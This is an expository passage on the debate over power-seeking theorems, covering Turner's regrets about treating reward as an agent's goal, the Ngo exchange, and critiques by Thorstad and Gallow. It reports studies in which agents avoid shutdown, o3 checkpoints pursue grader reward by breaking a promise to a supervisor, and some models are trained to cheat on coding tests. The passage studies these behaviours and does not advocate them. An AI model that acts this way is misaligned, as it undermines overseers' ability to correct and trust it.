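$$\mathbb{P}(A)=\frac{6w}{6w+18}=\frac{w}{w+3}.$$

With $w=3$ the two sets are equally likely, and with $w=27$ the agent picks $a$ 90% of the time. If the count is $n$ times higher for $B$, a bias of more than a factor of $n$ towards the other set reverses the prediction.

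Deep learning can have an enormous *inductive bias*, meaning that training produces some solutions much more readily than others that fit the data equally well. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, borrows an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two critics of counting arguments. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers of up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. If a network trains on 992 of these additions, $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ functions fit its training data perfectly, and almost all of them get nearly every other sum wrong. Trained networks nevertheless learn to add numbers they have not seen, because their inductive bias outweighs the far greater number of wrong functions. Turner was criticising the argument that AI systems will secretly scheme against their developers because more goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour, but the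 point also applies to power-seeking.

A critic replying under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* defended counting as a starting point for people who don't know how training works. The critic argued that researchers expect networks to generalise because decades of work selected methods that do, whereas there is no comparable record of highly capable systems keeping the goals their developers intended. This is a fair defence of counting as a first guess, but evidence about what training favours should quickly override that guess.

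In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to narrow the gap by counting only goals that fit the agent's training. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. They illustrate it with CoinRun, a game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

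Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in an unfamiliar state, where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose shutdown is optimal for some compatible goal, but the agent could instead visit another state repeatedly. Let $V$ be the expected number of discounted visits to that state, which exceeds 1 when the discount rate is high enough. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once in this model, so that reward must be at least $V$ times the repeatable state's reward. If the two rewards are swapped, returning to the repeatable state yields more reward than shutting down. With $n$ such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals in each orbit, which is 90 percent for $n=9$.

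The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that all rewards are non-negative, and that no training state is reachable from the new one. It also assumes that swapping rewards between unvisited states keeps the reward function consistent with the agent's training behaviour. That can fail if the agent could have reached those states during training, because a large reward there might have made different behaviour optimal.

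The most important assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. CoinRun suggests otherwise, since the agents consistently ran to the end of the level, and a uniform draw over all compatible reward functions would almost never produce such a simple goal. Krakovna and Kramar therefore rule out goals that conflict with training, but inductive bias still determines which of the remaining goals an agent learns. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney argues more generally that results with substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals give only limited support to instrumental convergence.

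### Reward as a training signal

In 2022 Turner also challenged the assumption that a trained agent's goal is its reward function, arguing that reward is not the optimization target. His argument concerned *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network's weights directly to make rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest of these, REINFORCE, the change to the weights $w$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

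$$\Delta w=\alpha\,G\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a\mid s).$$

Here $\pi_w(a\mid s)$ is the probability the network gives to the action, the gradient $\nabla_w$ is the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability fastest, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $G$ is the total reward that followed. Doubling $G$ doubles the change to the weights. The equation doesn't require the network to represent reward or have it as a goal.

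Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to the bin, and those are probably about rubbish, not the button. If the robot later learns what the button does, it may avoid pressing it, because rewarding itself for button-pressing would change what it cares about. Training selects for high reward and equally for anything that reliably comes with it, such as a clean floor. Turner pointed out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly pursue it.

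This removes a premise of the optimal-policy paper. Turner and colleagues had called optimal policies a reasonable formalisation of "highly intelligent agents". For systems trained by reinforcement learning, that holds only if the agent adopts its reward function as a goal and becomes very good at pursuing it. If training instils some other goal, a theorem about what is optimal for most reward functions need not describe most trained agents, however capable they are. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this in a footnote. Their own theorem requires only that changing the reward changes what the trained agent does, but how the agent's behaviour changes again depends on inductive bias.

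### The dispute over reward in 2024

In his 2024 post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner dismissed as nonsense Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximise reward. Several commenters objected that Turner had policy-gradient methods in mind and Bostrom did not. Bostrom had described systems that learn to estimate the future reward of states or actions and use those estimates to choose actions. One commenter pointed to DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and improves its behaviour by simulating what would happen next. It had reportedly achieved leading results on many tasks, and the commenter saw it as a clear step towards maximising utility.

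Others raised AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Turner replied that the network plays extremely well without the search, so most of the system's skill doesn't come from directly optimising reward. A critic answered that the network merely stores the results of earlier searches, and that with enough search the system converges on the true reward, giving up pieces whenever that makes winning more likely. Turner said he would agree if most of the optimisation came from searching against the reward signal. So the two sides partly disagreed about how much of a system's competence must come from search before reward counts as its target.

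One commenter who defended Turner's view complained that people can use "future algorithms will be different" as an excuse to ignore any present evidence, and noted that the core algorithms had changed little in three decades. Another commenter replied that predicting the future is the whole point of alignment research.

One commenter asked specifically about training capable systems for a very long time, with long chains of reasoning, on tasks that reward only the outcome. Turner conceded the danger, saying "You train for agency, you might well get agency," but was not convinced that it would lead to disaster by default. AI companies have since made large-scale reinforcement learning of roughly this kind a standard part of training.

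### Evidence from trained language models

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of training makes language models pursue reward. The team, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied four checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. These had been through reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training.

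A model that aims to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, behaves just like one that aims to help its users as long as the grader rewards helpful answers. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the models believed by training two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described, for example, a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and company leaders who prefer double ones. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy follows the preference its documents attribute to the grader, the model is sensitive to what it believes earns reward. The documents give the leaders the opposite preference because a model that learns only what the grader prefers might infer that everyone else prefers it too.

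The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a grader, users or company leaders. It identified the right authority in most cases, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. Across 14 coding evaluations of the o3 checkpoints, the preference for the grader rose over training, while preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

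The largest effect came from a task where the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then can't finish its work without it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40 and 24 percent. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87 percent before it read any documents, so the main change was that it broke its promise far less often after reading about a grader that rewards honesty.

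Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one stylistic choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, shifted by 15 points on the same choice, compared with 2 for the original.

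These results are evidence against a broad reading of Turner's argument, in which reward shapes a model's behaviour without ever becoming its goal. In a follow-up, Turner wrote that he had overlooked that language models already contain information about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about it from the start. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

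Turner's test for that prediction requires a model to choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied settings, and to try to influence the reward signal itself. Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes models that please the grader only as a means to some other goal. Their promise-breaking task can't test Turner's prediction either, because the model earns its supposed reward by finishing the work.

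## Turner's regrets and the replies to them (2022 to 2026)

Turner's opinion of the theorems changed quickly. In the abstract of his dissertation, which he posted on 23 June, Turner (2022) still argued that most agents' goals conflict with human ones, so an intelligent agent would "very probably resist correction". He later dated his main mistake to 25 July that year. By then he had spent thousands of hours proving theorems about reinforcement learning agents without realising that trained systems need not pursue reward. He regrets how he spent his time, what the theorems are about, and what readers might wrongly conclude from them, but not the proofs themselves.

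### Time better spent elsewhere

In a 2022 retrospective on his doctorate, Turner wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. When a colleague asked why, he suggested imagining someone in the future saying that alignment might have gone unsolved without that work. He found this hard to believe, though he thought the research was better than nothing. In an edit, he admitted that such a test can be unfair because rephrasing can make almost any research seem unimportant, but he thought it was fair here.

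The colleague, apparently Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, did find the story plausible. Other researchers might use the formalism to build systems that have no incentive to seek power, or that seek it only within safe limits. The paper also helped convince machine-learning researchers that alignment is hard. The colleague had often recommended it to people at DeepMind, especially those working on reinforcement learning, because a formal conference paper impressed them more than Omohundro's essay on AI drives.

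Krakovna did build on the formalism herself, in a 2023 paper with Kramar that counts only goals compatible with an agent's training. But the persuasiveness of Turner's original paper became a problem once he changed his mind. Reinforcement learning researchers already think in terms of optimal policies, so a theorem stated in those terms easily convinces them, and it misleads them if optimal policies are a poor guide to trained systems.

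### The exchange with Richard Ngo

Ngo had raised this problem before Turner had any results about suboptimal agents. Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Rewards usually add up over time and depend on what the agent observes, so an agent that finds a way to earn them can keep earning them that way for as long as the agent stays safe.

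Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. A highly intelligent agent that can plan far ahead but has no goals yet would probably develop such instrumental goals if trained on a random reward function. A randomly initialised neural network would probably get stuck in a mediocre strategy and never form the concept of a goal. Developers also control the rewards during training, so they might end up with an intelligent agent that lacks what large-scale ambition requires.

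Turner agreed that the path of training matters. Ngo then argued that thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided. He gave the example of a human whose neurons were arranged optimally for reproductive fitness. Such a person would probably be born with a vast store of knowledge, which doesn't help predict what people actually do.

Turner disagreed, saying that engineers often use algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, so anyone who thinks a design is unsafe at the optimum but safe in practice needs a strong explanation. He also argued that optimal behaviour is a sensible place to start because it is easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour. In a footnote he conceded that the convergence proofs cover tabular algorithms, which keep a separate entry for every state, and that nobody uses these for serious tasks. Ngo concluded from this that almost no interesting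 agent comes with such a proof. He added that he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in the strategy game StarCraft, but could say useful things about AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, such as that it would not take over the world.

Turner compared his method to modelling a cow as a sphere to work out how it rolls downhill, then asking which differences from a real cow matter. Ngo answered that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon. He called an optimal policy stored in a table "a cheat sheet", which resembles skill only in very simple cases. In his version of the analogy, Turner could make the cow spherical only by making it infinitely heavy, so what looked like a cow rolling downhill was a black hole swallowing the hill.

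Turner then tried to remove optimality from the definition. Let $A$ be any learning algorithm that takes a rewardless MDP $M$ and a reward function $R$ and produces a policy $A(M,R)$. One can average the return that this policy actually achieves from a state $s$ over a distribution of reward functions with cumulative distribution $F$:

$$\int V_R^{A(M,R)}(s,\gamma)\,dF(R).$$

He also gave an example of the bad reasoning Ngo had in mind. Suppose the laws of physics turn any agent that performs some convoluted series of actions into a god. Becoming a god at once is then optimal for the vast majority of goals, but a real agent might never find the series. Avoiding shutdown is different, because even people can see that most goals do better if the agent survives, so a superintelligent agent should see it too. Turner compared this to playing chess against Garry Kasparov. He could not predict Kasparov's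 opening, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him checkmate in two moves.

This is a good answer to the complaint about infinite computing power, but a weaker one to Ngo's final objection in the discussion, that the goals agents learn may look nothing like the reward functions they were trained on. Neural networks may easily learn to follow rules but rarely learn to plan towards outcomes. If so, training on almost any reward function would produce agents that do well without any convergent instrumental goals.

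The seven-state graph shows how much this matters. Treat "down" as shutdown, and suppose that, whatever the reward function, training produces a rule-follower that accepts shutdown with probability $q$ and otherwise an agent with the best long-run average reward. If the rewards are all different and every permutation is equally likely, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}(1-q),$$

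which is less than half once $q$ exceeds 1/3. The theorem about optimal policies remains true for every value of $q$, but it gives no information about what $q$ is.

Turner accepted at the time that the biases of training affect the result, but he remained "highly skeptical" that his idealised theory made anyone's reasoning worse. After changing his mind, he added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been very right and that not listening was "a serious error" that had made his work far less impactful. He still thought people could learn something interesting from the theorems, but about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology", meaning the goals an agent has developed and the concepts it plans with.

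Turner no longer believes his old defence, but others still use it. A critic replying under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* argued that if an AI system is misaligned even under the best assumptions about learning, imperfect learning is very unlikely to make it aligned while leaving it highly capable. He compared this to hoping a rocket will reach the moon because the equations of its orbit ignore some errors. The comparison is apt if the danger remains after small departures from the optimum. But an agent that never learns to pursue distant outcomes is far from the optimum, and may still be very good at its job. The critic doubts that such an agent could help defend the world against dangerous AI, which he thinks requires a system that keeps learning and aims at long-term consequences. So he and Turner disagree partly about which abilities future systems will need.

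### Pride, reluctance and the thought of retraction

Turner shared the retargetability paper online in February 2023 with unusual reluctance. He wrote that whenever he had imagined posting it, he had felt that sharing the result would "just make it worse", where "it" meant the usual worries about utility maximisation, which he now considered subtly misguided. He was much more excited about shard theory, a view he had developed with Quintin Pope. According to shard theory, people and trained AI systems have many goals that different situations activate, and one fixed utility function describes their behaviour badly.

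He still thought the result was informative about decision-makers that care about things, in the sense that they choose plans by how many diamonds or paperclips the plans lead to. He also preferred the paper to its predecessor. He thought the optimal-policy paper "super strongly" made the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target. The newer paper made it less strongly, in his view, because it discussed utility functions and learned policies and because he had edited it after noticing the mistake. He thought the newer paper had a chance of applying to realistic agents and was better for explaining power-seeking to machine-learning researchers.

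By then Turner had added disclaimers about reward to the optimal-policy paper, and he called the updated version "at least passable in this regard". He was still proud of the paper, thought it well written within its scope, and approved of its gloomier tone about AI risk. In September 2024 he added a footnote to his remark about the tone, saying he was no longer so pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment. He thought most of the remaining risk came from people misusing AI.

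A month later he explained part of what had changed. Between 2018 and 2021 he had expected advanced AI to take longer and to come through robotics and deep reinforcement learning. He found the actual path "much friendlier and softer", because AI systems had learned language and general concepts instead of competing with one another in simulated games. A reader could accept everything he says about reward and still reject this judgement about the likely path of AI. Developers have also come to rely much more on reinforcement learning since he formed it.

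In the same reflections, Turner looked back happily on the 281 theorems in his dissertation and said he felt conflicted about both papers. He had found elegant definitions for ideas that people had discussed only loosely. But the papers reflected what he called the "brash, loud confusion" of LessWrong around 2018, since they treated reward as the agent's goal. He wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the optimal-policy paper, so that it would stop "(potentially) misleading people" into using optimal policies to predict what reinforcement learning will produce.

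Scientists usually retract a paper because its results are wrong or its authors behaved badly. Turner alleged neither, and his disclaimers already address the misreading he fears. A retraction might stop the paper from misleading newcomers, but it would also suggest that the proofs are flawed. His complaint is about how people use the paper, which is close to what ofer told him in 2021.

### What the regrets mean for the 2021 post

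Turner has placed a warning on his website above the series of posts that includes "MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics". He writes that many posts in the series treat reward functions as specifying goals, and adds, "This is wrong, as I have argued at length."

The warning affects only part of the 2021 post. Turner's later doubts count against the last two steps of the post's recipe, the distribution over reward functions and the prediction about optimal policies. In expressing these regrets, he did not retract the claim that the encodings and the dynamics together determine the rewardless MDP.

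His note to Ngo makes that claim less useful, however. If the theorems are about goals inside the agent, the states that matter are the categories in which the agent plans. Designers choose the camera and the motor commands, but training produces the categories. A Pac-Man agent might receive every pixel of the screen and still plan in terms of two outcomes, being alive and being dead, so the number of possible screens wouldn't matter. In 2021 Turner could dismiss an interface this coarse because it violated the condition that the next state depend only on the present one, but an agent's own concepts don't have to meet that condition.

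Which concepts the agent uses is still a matter of fact, so the charge that the analyst simply picks the answer still doesn't apply. But analysts who disagree can no longer settle the matter by looking up the format of the inputs and outputs. They would have to find the concepts inside the network.

### Philosophers' assessments

An outside criticism in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) is very close to Turner's own. Thorstad describes a "wise fool problem" in which theorists imagine agents clever enough to disempower humanity but model them with simple tools from reinforcement learning. He suggests that people may be tempted to assume that a system trained by reinforcement learning learns only the optimal policy. This confuses the function that developers reward during training with whatever functions, if any, the system comes to optimise internally.

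Thorstad draws a more reassuring conclusion from this than Turner's argument supports. He argues that a system with rich internal representations should also be able to understand why disempowering humanity would be wrong, and that no one should simply assume it would fail to act on those reasons. In the 2026 paper, he illustrates this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. He asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes instructions disastrously literally, but weak evidence about motivation, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does when something is at stake.

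The 2026 paper focuses on problems that would remain even if every agent were optimal. Thorstad says the argument for catastrophe requires that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorems mainly concern avoiding shutdown. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try in the first place.

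Turner and colleagues filled this gap with a conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad finds no good way to derive it from the proofs. POWER measures how well an agent can expect to achieve its goals, and an agent whose goal is to save the whales can have plenty of it without harming anyone. Keeping options open may not require removing people either, since a world with fewer other agents might offer fewer choices. Turner doesn't mention this gap in his regrets, and a perfect theory of what training produces would not close it by itself.

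Thorstad's objection to counting permutations is closer to Turner's later thinking. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping her is best in only 6 of the 24 permutations of those values. He denies that this makes him lucky to be kind, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random, and adding more possible crimes to the list would hardly make him more likely to commit one. The same goes for an AI system with a reasonable capacity to learn values from reasonably good training. The example doesn't settle how reasonable the training has to be, which is an empirical question, but it makes the same point as the network that learns to add.

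The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants much more to the other side. He assumes that a superintelligent agent has random desires, valuing each complete way the world could go independently of the others, and asks what the agent would rationally do. He finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later. A bias means only that the agent is more likely to pick an option than if it drew lots. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources.

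Keeping options open can even conflict with survival. In Gallow's example, the agent can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death, and it faces the same choice again each time it survives. If the game lasts at most ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin by playing. An agent equally likely to adopt any of the eleven has about a 53 percent chance of dying. Turner and colleagues linked keeping options open to survival by assuming that death removes options and that surviving doesn't.

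A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that he was comparing individual plans when he should have been asking how the best plans begin. In the commenter's model, an agent makes small changes to the world over a million steps, and an early investment in technology makes every later change larger. The commenter argued that the vast majority of random goals would favour investing first. Gallow was not sure what would happen, because plans that include some power-seeking decisions are more numerous but often have less predictable results.

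The answer seems to depend on how the random goals are drawn. If the agent always has $n$ actions, their effects are certain, and every complete history gets its own independent value, then the investment, like any other first action, begins the best history only $1/n$ of the time. If similar worlds have similar values, larger changes let the agent reach a wider range of values, and investing becomes attractive. Another commenter thought that similar worlds should have similar values, and that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that training produces. Turner, starting from machine learning, reached the same conclusion. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what, if anything, future AI systems will want.

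Tarsney's proof that sets of options cannot all be ranked by power raises a different difficulty from Turner's, since it would hold even if the agent pursued its reward perfectly. Tarsney still sees some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, especially for agents within reach of absolute power. But such an agent would need goals that absolute power serves, and Ngo asked Turner whether training produces such goals.
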